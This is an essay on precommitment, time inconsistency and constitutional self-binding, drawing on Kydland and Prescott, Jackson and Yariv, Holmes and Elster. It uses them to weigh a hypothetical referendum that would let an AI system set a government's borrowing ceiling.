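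One can reach the best row of the table without an override. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues for a banker who has society's weights but a lower inflation target. In the example, a banker told to aim for inflation of −2 would deliver zero in ordinary years and 1.5 in the slump. So the right instructions for a delegate may differ from an accurate statement of what the people want. This matters for AI systems because their designers would naturally try to state the people's goal as accurately as they could.

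### What it costs to break the borrowing ceiling

Time inconsistency gives even thrifty voters a reason to want a ceiling on government borrowing. A country borrows by selling bonds, some of which run for decades. Lenders accept a low interest rate if they expect the country to borrow moderately in future. But once they have bought the bonds, the government can borrow a great deal more, which makes default or inflation more likely and the existing bonds less valuable. Lenders can foresee this, so they demand a higher rate on every loan from the start.

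Governments are also tempted to inflate because inflation shrinks the real value of debts fixed in their own currency. Barro and Gordon estimated that in 1981, when the United States owed about 1 trillion dollars, each extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about 10 billion dollars to the government. That was roughly what it earned in a year by issuing new money.

A ceiling could lower the interest rate if lenders expected it to hold. Their confidence would depend on how hard it is to break, and when an override takes a two-thirds vote in two successive sessions, that depends on how many seats the government has. A governing coalition with 210 of the 300 seats can override the AI system on its own if it waits for the second session, while one with 160 seats needs 40 votes from its opponents. In terms of the table, an override is very easy for the first government and may be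 impossible for the second, under the same law. Lenders would therefore have to follow opinion polls to judge whether the ceiling will hold.

Unlike Lohmann's fixed cost, a supermajority requirement can become easier to meet when the country most needs to borrow. In a severe slump, opposition members may see the need for borrowing as clearly as ministers do. But they also know how badly the government needs their votes, and they can ask for something in return.

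The delay is harder to defend as it stands. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. Lenders can't be surprised by a change announced two years ahead, so the delay removes most of the gain from breaking a promise. But Kydland and Prescott wanted changes to be slow "in all but emergency situations", and the ceiling has no such exception. It would come closer to the row with a price of 2 if a two-thirds vote could override it immediately in an emergency, with the override lapsing after a year unless a second vote confirmed it.

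Lohmann's scheme also relies on the banker giving way before the government overrides the bank's decision. An AI system would do this only if its instructions told it to estimate what parliament would tolerate, and its decisions would then depend, at least partly, on what parliament currently wants. Without such instructions, parliament would have to go through the full override procedure in every slump, and the country would suffer the harm from overriding that is only a threat in Lohmann's model.

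The official override also doesn't help if there is an easier way out. If parliament could repeal the whole arrangement by simple majority, or let a state-owned railway company borrow outside the ceiling, lenders would judge how hard the arrangement is to break by that easier route. And because the grant of power lapses after twelve years, someone who buys a thirty-year bond gets no promise about the last eighteen.

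Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules in a democracy because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. Anyone can check whether the government has exceeded the borrowing ceiling, but few people could tell whether the AI system had set the ceiling as its mandate required.

### Two citizens who never change their minds

In Kydland and Prescott's model, citizens all want the same thing. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, asked what happens when people differ only in how patient they are. Each person in their model discounts at a constant rate, so by Strotz's test none of them will go back on a plan.

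Suppose two such citizens make every decision together and their interests count equally. The impatient one values something a year away at 0.5 of what it would be worth today, and the patient one at 0.9. Each further year multiplies the value by the same factor. They must choose between getting 10 each now and 14 each next year.

The 10 is worth 10 to each citizen, or 20 in total. The 14 is worth 7 to the impatient citizen and 12.6 to the patient one, or 19.6 in total, so together they choose the 10.

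If both dates are a year later, the choice is between 10 next year and 14 the year after. The 10 is worth 5 to one citizen and 9 to the other, for a total of 14. The 14 is worth 3.5 and 11.34, for a total of 14.84, so together they prefer to wait for the 14. After a year, they add up the values afresh. The totals are again 20 for the 10 and 19.6 for the 14, so they take the 10.

Yet the impatient citizen preferred the 10 at both distances, and the patient one always preferred the 14. The reversal comes from adding their valuations together. An impatient person puts little value on a distant reward, so the patient citizen's preference mostly determines decisions about the distant future. As the date approaches, the impatient citizen values the rewards more, and her preference has more influence on the total.

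Jackson and Yariv proved that if people differ at all in their patience, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimous agreement must either be time-inconsistent or follow one person's preferences. Majority voting doesn't help because, unless the range of options is very narrow, it produces cycles in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. *Present bias and collective dynamic choice in the lab* reports their experiments in which people chose for a group whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the choosers were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

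The pair's joint decisions look the same as those of the man who counts everything in the future at 60 per cent. Like him, the pair takes 10 over 14 when the 10 is immediate and plans to wait when it isn't. The pair does this because two people with steady preferences disagree, not because either gives in to impulse. Binding themselves today to wait for the 14 would therefore favour one citizen over the other rather than protect a wiser self from a weaker one. The patient citizen would get his way next year, and the impatient one would lose the 10 she has wanted all along.

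*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a later review, recommends describing a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions rather than a single one, which makes the source of the inconsistency easier to see. In the example, each year's function gives the two citizens equal weight again. If they instead kept the weights that their first decision gave to each future year, they would stick to every plan. But after ten years the impatient citizen's interests would count for about one 350th as much as the patient citizen's, which is close to letting the patient citizen decide everything.

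Electorates may still be impulsive, but a country's habit of planning to save and then borrowing is poor evidence of it, because a country of perfectly steady people would do the same if some were more patient than others. The first premise of the argument for the ceiling relied on what the people as a whole think wise on reflection, but these two citizens share no such judgment for the borrowing to violate. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups need commitment devices to avoid reversals, but their theorem gives no reason to think that the commitment should favour the patient.

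### How much agreement the argument needs

Kydland and Prescott assume, in the first line of their abstract, an "agreed-upon, fixed social objective function". Barro and Gordon likewise set aside any differences between individuals over how bad inflation and unemployment are. But the argument can still hold when citizens disagree about some things.

Suppose a citizen minds inflation only a quarter as much as everyone else. Her loss under a kept promise of zero inflation is still 4. Under discretion it is 5, with 1 from inflation and 4 from output. She gains less from binding the government than her neighbours do, but she still gains, because the extra inflation benefits nobody. Everyone who dislikes inflation at all can therefore agree to the rule. Kydland and Prescott's workers don't even share a goal with the capitalists whose property they promise to respect. They only need to want higher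 wages for themselves, and to keep wanting them for as long as the promise has to last.

So the argument for binding a government works well where discretion leaves everyone worse off by their own standards. Part of the case for a borrowing ceiling fits this description. If lenders charge the country higher interest because they don't trust its future parliaments, taxpayers of every party pay for it, and a rule that lowered the rate would suit them all.

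Most disputes about borrowing are different, because the borrowed money buys something. Suppose half the country wants to borrow for a new railway and leave part of the bill to later taxpayers, and the other half thinks this is unfair to them. If the first half wins the vote and the railway is built, its supporters get what they wanted at a price they were willing to pay. The two sides never agreed on a better plan and then failed to carry it out, so time inconsistency gives neither side a reason to be bound. A borrowing ceiling low enough to stop the railway would give its opponents their way for up to twelve years. The AI system would have to take a side each time it set the ceiling, and its instructions could not specify which side the people were on, because the people were divided.

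## Holmes: constraints that make self-rule possible

Elster and the economists ask why a people would want to bind itself, but an older objection holds that it can't. Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French defender of absolute monarchy, held that a king is not subject to his own laws, because nobody can give himself an order that he is unable to withdraw. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that whoever can bind can also release, so someone bound only to himself is not bound. The political theorist Stephen Holmes took the epigraph of "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" from Rousseau, who similarly wrote that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. If the people are sovereign in a democracy, the objection applies to them as much as to a king.

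### Two kinds of unlimited power

Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, compares the objection to the puzzle of whether God can make a stone he cannot lift. Suppose a parliament can make any law it likes. If it makes a law that no later parliament can repeal, then repealing that law is something parliament cannot do. If it can't make such a law, its power was already limited.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart addressed the puzzle by distinguishing two kinds of omnipotence. A legislature with continuing omnipotence can do anything at any time except limit its later powers. A legislature with self-embracing omnipotence can permanently limit its own power, after which it is no longer omnipotent. Both ideas are coherent, and logic alone doesn't determine which one fits a given country.

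British courts treat Parliament's power as the continuing kind, though they may hold Parliament to a particular form of words. In Law's 2005 example, if Parliament had required an unmistakably clear statute for leaving the European Union, the courts would have enforced that requirement, but a clear statute would have been enough to leave. Parliament can also get around a supermajority requirement with an ordinary statute. In 2011 it enacted that MPs could vote for an early election only by a two-thirds majority. When the government fell short of two-thirds in October 2019, it introduced a short bill naming an election date, which needed only a simple majority, and the Commons passed it the next day.

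A parliament like that could get round the borrowing ceiling's two-thirds override in the same way, so the ceiling would have to be in a constitution that parliament cannot amend by simple majority, and courts would have to be willing to enforce it. Even then the restraint would not be absolute. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, argues that article 79 of the German constitution, which bans certain amendments, could itself be amended first. Many German lawyers reject that reading, but it is hard to deny his broader point that a constitution stops working if enough people ignore it.

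So Hobbes was right that a people can't make itself unable to change its mind. But Elster also counted it as self-binding to make an option less attractive, and Hobbes's argument doesn't rule that out, because it covers only someone who is bound to himself alone. A sovereign can give other people the power to hold it to its word and a reason to use that power.

### How the English Crown gained by losing power

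Bodin, though an absolutist, saw the use of such limits. According to St. John's review of Holmes's 1995 book *Passions and Constraint*, Bodin advised the king not to try to save souls or punish heretics, because the attempt would fail and provoke rebellion. The king was to hold back for his own advantage, not out of moral scruple. Holmes calls Bodin the father of "positive constitutionalism" and extends this advice from the king to the people.

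The standard historical case is England, where the Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money and repaid it late or only in part. Mechanick (2026), in *The paradox of power*, takes an example from a 1989 study by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. The Crown raised a forced loan of £111,891 in 1604–5, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609. The courts gave lenders little protection because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

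After the revolution of 1688, only Parliament could authorise taxes, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Lenders concluded that the Crown would now pay its debts. The Crown then borrowed far more, at much lower interest rates, and could afford a major war against France. The French monarchy accepted no comparable limits and could not raise money on the same scale. In Law's account, it eventually went bankrupt and its king was guillotined.

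A government can still lose by being unable to bind itself. Mechanick cites the American office that awarded grants under the CHIPS programme. Some applicants wanted courts to judge the government's conduct by the reasonableness standard usual in commercial contracts. The office's lawyers concluded that they had no authority to agree, and the applicants remained uneasy about dealing with a government that kept so much discretion.

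The English case is good evidence that limits can enable a government to do more, although Mechanick acknowledges that the Crown's promise to repay was not the only reason for the boom in borrowing. It is much weaker evidence about self-binding, because Parliament imposed the limits on the Crown after the previous king had lost his throne. The Crown's gains were also financial and military. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, remarks that a government that commits itself to repaying loans is trying to become a Siren, luring money out of lenders' pockets. Easier borrowing gives rulers a reason to accept limits, but it doesn't show whether the people they rule are any better at governing themselves.

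Law also warns of the opposite danger, which he calls overcommitment. A restraint strong enough to satisfy every lender may permanently hobble the government, even after it has done enough to earn their trust.

### Rules that create the activity they govern

Holmes's main argument about democracy is that a people with no rules could not act at all. This argument doesn't depend on the example of credit, where the Crown could already act before 1688 and the new limits let it do more.

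Some rules restrict what people could already do, as a speed limit of 65 restricts drivers who could go 80. Other rules, which philosophers call constitutive, create the activity they govern. Without the rules of chess, someone can push a piece of wood across a board but can't give checkmate, and no player thinks of those rules as an attack on her freedom to play chess. Grammar is likewise an enabling constraint, a limit that gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. Speakers accept restrictions on how they put words together, which lets them tell each other things. Sánchez-Cuenca gives political examples. The candidate with a majority of the votes counts as president, and a text that the legislature approves by a set procedure counts as a statute. He quotes Holmes's half-joking summary that "without tying their own hands, the people will have no hands".

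This argument works even if everyone is perfectly rational. Suppose a country with five regions of equal size votes on whether to borrow for a railway. In two regions 90 per cent of voters want it, and in the other three 30 per cent do. If officials count individual votes, the railway wins with 54 per cent. If each region gets one vote, it loses by three to two. Voting on how to count won't settle the matter if people back whichever method gets them the result they want, because each method would win a vote counted by that method.

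The people in this country need a rule in place before they vote, even though none of them is drunk, impulsive or confused about what they want. In his 2012 chapter, Holmes says that collective choice presupposes majority rule and therefore cannot produce it. Kis likewise reads the argument as holding for people who are "rational all the way down". Those who lose under one procedure always have a reason to call for another, so if the procedure can be challenged at any moment, no decision is final.

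This is also Holmes's answer to Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine, who wanted each generation to be free of the laws of the last. A generation that inherits a working voting system can use it to decide on matters such as railways. Without one, it would first have to settle who may vote and how, with no agreed way of doing so. The inherited system also leaves the generation free to want things its ancestors never thought of. Ulysses guarded against a particular song, but Holmes says that constitutional limits serve "future aims currently unknown" (quoted in Consani, 2015, *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*).

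Some of Holmes's other examples fit this argument less well. He compares constitutional limits to putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom, and to laws that stop workers from agreeing to less than the minimum wage. The sleeper is weak-willed, like Elster's smokers, but the workers may not be. Each may sensibly accept low pay over no job, even if all of them would be better off if nobody could undercut the others. Consani concludes that Holmes still relies on a kind of weakness of will. He does in the alarm clock example, but his argument about procedures doesn't depend on that assumption.

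Sánchez-Cuenca sees a more serious problem with the comparison to grammar. A people needs some set of rules, but that doesn't show that it needs its current ones, or that they should be hard to change. Nobody entrenches grammar, because nobody gains by breaking it. But electoral rules help decide who wins, so some coalition would always do better under different ones. If these rules could be changed without difficulty, he argues, politics would become an endless contest over them, with no time for anything else.

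That is a fair reason for some entrenchment, though perhaps not much. The British Parliament can change electoral law by simple majority, yet Britain has not constantly argued about how to count votes. Habit and the fear of retaliation after the next election may keep rules stable enough without a legal barrier.

### Agreeing not to discuss something

Holmes (1988), in *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission*, describes old friends in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who avoid the subject of Israel to stay friends. Groups of every kind avoid some subjects, because they can't discuss everything at once and one quarrel can take up all their attention or permanently damage their willingness to work together. Legislators use gag rules for the same reasons. They keep a divisive issue off the agenda so that they can cooperate on the rest, much as Bodin wanted his king to leave religion alone.

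But silence usually helps one side. Between 1836 and 1844 the American House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery. This may have helped its members work together, but it did nothing for enslaved people. The losers of an ordinary vote can try to win later, whereas a gag rule stops them from raising the subject. A gag rule may still be worth having if the likely alternative is civil war, but its defenders have to argue for that case by case.

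One could defend an AI-set borrowing ceiling as a gag rule that spares parliament a bitter argument every year. But the friends in Cambridge don't have to decide anything about Israel, whereas a country has to decide how much to borrow, even if the answer is nothing, so if parliament doesn't choose the limit, somebody or something else must.

### Whether fixing a procedure is precommitment

Waldron doubts that Holmes is talking about precommitment. As Kis reports the objection, a community that settles on a way of making decisions has made a "procedural pre-decision". Whatever the procedure produces will be valid, whereas Ulysses deliberately excluded a particular outcome, swimming to the island.

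Sánchez-Cuenca reaches a similar conclusion. Nobody says that the rules of chess commit a player to moving the king one square at a time, because the player never had any other way to move it. He also distinguishes committing to keep a rule in place from committing to do what the rule requires. A government that entrenches a ban on Sunday shopping makes the ban hard to repeal, but the ban itself restrains only shopkeepers, whereas an entrenched ban on subsidies to state-owned firms also restrains the government.

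Sánchez-Cuenca applies this to American tariffs. If the Constitution had given the president control of trade policy, that would have been one more rule of the game. But it gave control to Congress, so Congress had a power it could give up. In 1934, after a bad experience with its 1930 tariff act, Congress let the president cut tariffs by up to half for three years, and Sánchez-Cuenca counts this as a commitment. He admits that the distinction may sound ad hoc, since the president ends up with the same power either way, and he would not mind if others called the constitutional version a "preventive commitment".

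Kis replies that political procedures are rarely neutral between outcomes. When one procedure is more likely than another to lead to correct decisions, which he calls epistemic asymmetry, people adopt it partly to block the mistakes that the other would let through. Some constitution-makers have chosen procedures for that reason. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, James Madison predicted that a growing number of poor citizens would "secretly sigh" for a more equal distribution of wealth. Sánchez-Cuenca says that Madison saw the Senate as the safeguard against this danger.

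The reply succeeds, but it weakens Holmes's position. The rules of chess seem innocent because they don't favour either player. A Senate designed to protect property favours those who have it, so Madison needed to show that redistribution would be a mistake, and an analogy with grammar can't show that. A rule that excludes more outcomes fits the idea of precommitment better but resembles grammar less. St. John's main complaint is similarly that Holmes refuses to see any necessary tension between constitutional limits and majority rule.

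Waldron's objection also leaves open the possibility that a people cannot govern itself without a fixed procedure, even if fixing one is only a pre-decision.

### Three jobs for an AI system

Holmes's argument suggests testing any proposed binding by whether it leaves later citizens more able to decide together than they would be without it. Consani objects that Holmes judges democracy by its results, so he would have to call even a technocracy democratic if it protected rights and looked after everyone's welfare. But a technocracy would fail this test however well it did those things, because its citizens would have little left to decide. The test also has to count losses, since a rule can help people decide one matter while stopping them from deciding another.

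An AI system could be limited to counting votes and publishing the public accounts. Citizens can't decide anything by ballot until somebody counts the votes, and they can't judge a government's borrowing without knowing how much it has borrowed. Neither job rules out any policy. The government of the day would gain from a false count or flattering accounts, so there is good reason to keep both jobs out of its control.

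But this only supports entrenching honest counts and prompt accounts, not using AI to produce them. People have long counted votes by hand, so the need for a reliable method is not a reason to use AI in particular. If nobody could check the system's count against the ballots, whoever controlled the system could choose the government, and citizens would be worse off than they were with clerks.

A system that enforces a ceiling set by parliament does a job more like that of the English judges after 1688. Suppose parliament votes that the government may borrow up to 3 per cent of national income this year, and the system blocks any bond sale beyond that. Ministers can't quietly ignore the vote, which gives parliament more control over borrowing. The arrangement passes the test as long as parliament can change the figure by an ordinary vote.

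If it can't, the ceiling restrains later parliaments too, and the case becomes harder. Sánchez-Cuenca discusses a proposed amendment to the American Constitution that would have required a balanced budget except in a declared war or when three-fifths of each house agreed to a specific excess. He calls it "not enabling in any sense of this word", because it forbids one result of ordinary politics and has nothing to do with the rules by which politics is conducted. That goes slightly too far, since lenders might reward such a government with lower interest rates, as they rewarded the Crown, though he doubts that deficits affect rates much. But cheaper credit would only make particular policies more affordable, without giving citizens a new way to agree on them.

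In the hypothetical referendum, voters let the AI system choose the ceiling too, and here the comparison with grammar no longer applies. Parliament could already decide how much to borrow, just as drivers could already go at 80. The referendum takes that decision away from ordinary majorities for twelve years without creating any new collective ability.

Supporters of the ceiling can also argue that lenders may put more trust in a limit that politicians don't choose. That is the economists' argument, though, and as Sánchez-Cuenca points out, a delegate has to be independent to be credible, but the more independent it is, the more easily it can use its power against the people who gave it. Parliament might also save time by no longer debating the total, but it would have less to decide in that time because the ceiling limits what it can do about taxes, schools and railways.

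Holmes's argument would be stronger in a country whose parliament was too divided to agree on any figure. An automatic ceiling would then allow it to pass a budget. But reusing last year's figure would end the deadlock just as well, without an AI system's judgment. And if deadlock is the problem, the automatic figure need only apply until an ordinary majority votes for a different one. Later citizens would gain a fallback and keep the power to decide, but the referendum would hardly have bound anyone, because parliament could replace the figure at any time.

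## Elster's later doubts: constitutions bind other people

Holmes's argument about procedures does not depend on the story of Ulysses. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, he described as "abortive" Elster's attempt to use that story to explain how a people could impose a constitution on itself. He noted that even Elster now acknowledged how little the story explained.

Elster had changed his mind by the time he published *Ulysses Unbound*, twenty-one years after his first book on the subject. He credits his friend and mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, whose objection to the first book was that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster considers this "too stark", but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses bound himself to the mast but also put wax in the ears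 of the rowers, who were not asked.

### What Elster took back

The only claim Elster retracted outright was his 1979 suggestion that voters use periodic elections to guard against their own impulsiveness. He now called this a mistake of functional explanation, which means explaining an institution by a benefit it has without showing that anybody created or kept it for that reason. A four-year gap between elections may well calm voters down, but that doesn't show that voters chose the gap for that purpose. "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind," he wrote, in a passage that Rothwell quotes.

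Elster said he had earlier come close to claiming that people adopt constitutions to bind themselves, and that societies ought to adopt them. He now found both claims "eminently contestable", which is weaker than calling them false. He still treated precommitment by individuals as real and often sensible, but he no longer treated a collectivity as an individual "writ large".

Voters in a referendum on the borrowing ceiling make a choice on a known day, for reasons they could state, so the mistake about elections does not apply to the ceiling. Elster's other doubts, about what those reasons are and whom the choice restrains, still apply.

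### A self with one part in charge

Rothwell illustrates the divided self with a person who badly wants to dye her hair green but knows she would soon regret it. On Elster's account, as Rothwell presents it, such a person is divided vertically. One part of her is in charge, in the sense that it can make long-term plans to restrain the impulsive parts. Elster concluded that "[s]ociety has neither an ego nor an id." Its divisions are horizontal, with groups side by side and none having an inherently stronger claim than the others to represent the general interest.

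The two citizens in Jackson and Yariv's model differ only in patience. The patient one can say that he represents the country's better judgment and his neighbour its appetite. She can answer that he is a miser who never lets anyone enjoy anything. Both have steady preferences and can plan ahead, so neither has the standing over the other that a sober man has over himself when drunk.

Bruce Ackerman's theory escapes this objection in principle, because it gives authority to rare occasions of long public argument rather than to any one group. Whether it does so in practice depends on how people write constitutions, which Elster studied for much of the 1990s.

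### What the framers wanted

In his 1995 lecture *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster sorted the motives of constitution-makers into interest, passion and reason. He defined reason as an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights. He took most of his examples from Philadelphia in 1787, Paris in 1789–91 and Eastern Europe after 1989.

Elster thought personal interest, the narrowest kind, was relatively marginal, but he found a blatant case in the Czech constitution of 1992. The Czech parliament created a second chamber, the Senate, and many people saw this as a bribe. Czech members of the federal assembly would get seats in it in return for voting to abolish the federation, and with it their own jobs. Once the federation had gone, the Czech deputies broke the promise because they wanted to keep their rivals out of the public eye. Three years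 later, nobody had scheduled Senate elections. The same deputies used the constitution to give themselves immunity from prosecution on any matter unless parliament consented, which Elster says was essentially a way to get rid of traffic penalties.

Group interest explains much more. Large parties usually want majority elections in single-member districts, and small parties want proportional representation. At Philadelphia the small states held out for an equal vote in the Senate. Gunning Bedford told the Convention that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Gouverneur Morris replied a few days later that the country had to be united, by the sword if persuasion failed. The small states got their equal vote, and Wyoming and California have the same number of senators because of that bargain. The Senate may also restrain hasty majorities,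 which is how people often defend a second chamber.

Elster conjectured that institutions also serve their own interests, so a parliament that writes a constitution will favour parliaments. He checked this against the new constitutions of Eastern Europe. Assemblies with one chamber (Hungary, Slovakia, Bulgaria) created parliaments with one chamber, and assemblies with two (Poland, Romania) created parliaments with two. The Czech Republic, because of the bribe, was the exception. Almost all of the constitutions also let parliament amend them without a referendum and without waiting for the next parliament to agree. But the conjecture did not predict the constitutional courts, which were given strong powers in most of these countries although no court had taken part in the drafting. Half a dozen countries is a small sample, and the theory missed an important feature of their constitutions,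 so cynicism about framers would go too far.

Constitution-makers sometimes overreach. Elster gives an example from 1814 in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*. The victorious allies needed the support of Napoleon's senators to bring back the Bourbon kings, and the senators drafted a constitution that granted themselves strong powers and extravagant privileges. The public was so indignant that Louis XVIII was able to defeat the senators.

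The people a constitution binds are mostly minorities, rivals and successors. In Bulgaria, ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting in 1990–91 and adopted some of the most illiberal provisions in the region, at the expense of the Turkish-speaking Muslim minority. The prejudiced majority writes the very constitution that, according to believers in precommitment, should protect such a minority. At the Philadelphia convention, Elbridge Gerry tried to bind successors, most of them not yet born, by proposing to limit the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones.

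### Versailles in the summer of 1789

Elster found that people almost always write constitutions in the wake of a crisis, such as a revolution, a lost war or the collapse of a regime. Sweden's constitution of 1974 is one of very few exceptions. Because of this pattern, he says, "it is not obvious that the framers will be particularly sober", as Peter is in the older analogy when he ties himself up.

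The first French constitution is an example. In 1789 the King's finances were in ruins, the last harvest had failed and the winter had been harsh. He summoned the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, to raise revenue. The commoners had as many delegates as the other two estates together, so it mattered how the assembly counted votes. If each estate had one vote, the clergy and nobles would win by two to one, whereas if each delegate had one, the commoners would need only a few defectors. Each side argued for the method under which it would win, and the commoners prevailed. Many delegates had arrived with instructions to vote by estate and to give the King an absolute veto over legislation, but the assembly decided to ignore those instructions.

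In early July the King moved more troops close to Versailles, where the assembly was sitting. Everyone understood this as a threat, and Mirabeau answered with one of his own, warning that the soldiers might forget they were soldiers by contract and remember that they were men by nature. The King claimed that the troops were there to control Paris and offered to move the assembly to Noyon or Soissons, out of their way. But the assembly would then have lost the Paris crowds, the only force it had. It asked him again to withdraw the troops. The Bastille fell the next day, and the King agreed to withdraw them.

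At the end of August the assembly turned to the basic institutions of the state. Three leading delegates, Barnave, Duport and Lameth, offered a deal to another, Mounier. They would accept a second chamber and an absolute veto for the King. In return, the King would lose the power to dissolve the assembly, the second chamber could delay laws but not block them, and conventions would meet periodically to revise the constitution. Mounier refused. He said he would not make concessions on a matter of principle, but later historians thought he refused because he was sure of winning.

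He lost on both points. Radical delegates had insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of the members who opposed them circulated in Paris. Fear led many delegates to speak and vote against their convictions, and Elster thinks it was a major reason the second chamber and the absolute veto were defeated.

A second chamber that can slow down a law is a standard way to protect a people from its impulses. The French framers were frightened, and they rejected a second chamber partly under the pressure of the moment. They did not provide for judicial review either, so their constitution could do little to restrain a later assembly acting out of fear.

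Waiting for calmer times may not help, because nobody has to compromise when nothing is urgent. Elster notes that Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992 both tried to make constitutional changes without an emergency, and neither succeeded.

Passion may also be a weaker reason to distrust a decision than Elster supposes. In *Institutional Cures for Cognitive Ailments*, a review of Elster's 2013 book *Securities Against Misrule*, Barber argues that anger at an injustice, or pity for its victims, can alert people to the need for action. He imagines a legislature stirred to rescue a vulnerable community abroad. If procedure delays the vote until the passion fades, the members may decide that a rescue is too burdensome, and there is no neutral point from which to judge which decision was right. This is a fair defence of angry framers, but it applies equally to the angry majorities they want to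 restrain, so it does little to revive the picture of Peter sober binding Peter drunk.

### What framers make, others can unmake

Elster also doubts whether constitutions can bind at all. A man who wants to stop himself drinking can rely on people and institutions outside his control, but a society has nothing outside itself to rely on except bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which can only add penalties for breaking a commitment.

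The Philadelphia delegates knew that an inherited restraint can be weak, because they ignored the rules meant to bind them while writing stricter ones for everybody else. The Continental Congress had told them to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a new constitution. They sent it to special state conventions instead of the state legislatures and declared that nine states would be enough to ratify it, although their instructions called for unanimity.

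Framers can try to avoid such a fate by allowing for amendment, but then they face a dilemma. In Elster's terms, a constitution that nobody can change may become a suicide pact, but one that people can change when they are desperate may fail to prevent a suicide.

This is the weakest of Elster's doubts, because by his own earlier account a restraint can bind merely by making an option harder to take. Rothwell is surprised that Elster retreated here instead of insisting on that account. The arithmetic of Lohmann's override also supports it, since the country in that example did best when breaking the commitment was difficult but possible.

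Elster returned to the subject in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), where he separates the reasons for precommitment from the techniques, and strategic precommitment from the non-strategic kind. Strategic precommitment aims to influence other people's behaviour. A general who burns the bridge behind his army does so partly to show the enemy that his army can't retreat. A smoker's decision to throw away his cigarettes is non-strategic because he is trying to control only his own behaviour. These distinctions complicate the traditional claim that a decision made calmly forestalls decisions made in passion. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster had already observed that people sometimes precommit themselves against anger and sometimes *to* anger, because being angry helps them get their way.

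Some people vote for the borrowing ceiling as a strategic precommitment, not out of self-distrust or a wish to restrain the other party. A voter may trust herself completely and still want lenders to charge the country less, which is the economists' reason for the ceiling.

### Who binds whom under the borrowing ceiling

Suppose the country has 10 million voters, 7 million of them turn out, and the ceiling passes with 55 per cent. Then 3.85 million people, or 38.5 per cent of the electorate, have voted for it. If 1.5 per cent of voters die each year and the same number come of age, only about 3.2 million of those supporters are left by the twelfth year. Fewer than a third of the people living under the ceiling will have voted for it, and some of those supporters will have wanted to restrain somebody else.

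Ordinary laws also bind people who voted against them or were too young to vote, but a majority as large as the one that passed an ordinary law can repeal it. Opponents of the ceiling would need 200 of the 300 seats, twice, to repeal what its supporters passed with 55 per cent of the vote.

Voters would approve a sentence or two on a ballot paper, but the AI system would follow a longer statement of its objective, which somebody has to write. If the finance ministry writes it, then by Elster's reasoning about institutions we should expect an objective that gives that ministry more power over the spending ministries. If the governing coalition writes it in the last months before an election it expects to lose, we should expect an objective that suits that coalition in opposition.

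This would be hard to spot from the text. In Elster's account, framers nearly always present their interests as the public good, and they often have to water down a proposal to make it presentable. Many who wanted to keep the poor from voting did not dare to propose a wealth test, so they proposed a literacy test, which sounded impartial and excluded mostly the same people. Similarly, a party that dislikes the railway could hardly write "no railways" into the system's objective, but it could have the system count the full cost of construction in the year of building and leave out pensions that the state has promised but not yet paid. Both are ordinary accounting choices, but together they would make railways look ruinously expensive compared with pensions, which would appear to cost nothing.

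Vague wording raises a different problem. Elster advises constituent assemblies to keep experts in the background, partly because lawyers resist the deliberate ambiguities that may be necessary for agreement. An objective such as "keep the debt sustainable without needless harm to growth" could win votes from both supporters and opponents of the railway. With a constitution, the two sides can keep arguing over its meaning in parliament and in court. Here the AI system would decide what the objective meant every year when it set the ceiling, and at least one side would be bound to something it never agreed to.

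The timing would probably be bad as well. A country is most likely to hold such a referendum just after a debt crisis, when voters are frightened and the government needs to impress lenders quickly. An objective drafted then might be far too strict for the ten ordinary years that followed. Elster recommends letting some time pass before a constitution takes effect, which weakens short-term and partisan motives, but he concedes that countries in a crisis can rarely wait.

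Elster's later remedy was to improve the assembly and leave it free. As Barber describes *Securities Against Misrule*, Elster looks for procedures that keep self-interest, passion, prejudice and bias out of a body's decisions, and then accepts whatever it decides. He even denies that judges should overrule a legislature that is "properly elected and properly organized". He would probably object to an AI system overruling it for the same reason. He would more likely ask parliament to change how it votes on budgets, for instance by discussing them first in a closed committee, where members can change their minds, and then in public, where they have to give reasons.

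### Majorities that did hold themselves back

Elster's own research shows that Seip's "never" is wrong. After communism fell in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers in Civic Forum, the movement that had led the revolution, wrote the law for electing the constituent assembly. Havel liked majority voting because it lets people choose individuals and not just parties. But it would also have let Civic Forum sweep the elections, as Solidarity had done in Poland in June 1989, so he chose proportional representation, which gave seats even to the communists. One of his collaborators told Elster, "we were winners that accepted a degree of self-limitation." Elster also reports that in Germany in 1919 the Social Democrats wrote votes for women into the constitution, knowing that this would hurt them at the polls.

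These people admirably put fairness ahead of their own advantage. Havel, for example, was not afraid that Civic Forum would regret a landslide. Their choice isn't much like that of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast to get what he wanted.

Two other cases are closer to the *Odyssey*, because the people involved foresaw a weakness of their own and removed the occasion for it. Despite the fear and bargaining among its members, the French assembly of 1789 adopted Robespierre's proposal to bar them from the first ordinary legislature, so that they would not be tempted to design a parliament to suit themselves. The Philadelphia delegates agreed at the outset to keep their debates secret, because they knew that people are often too vain to give up a position they have taken in public.

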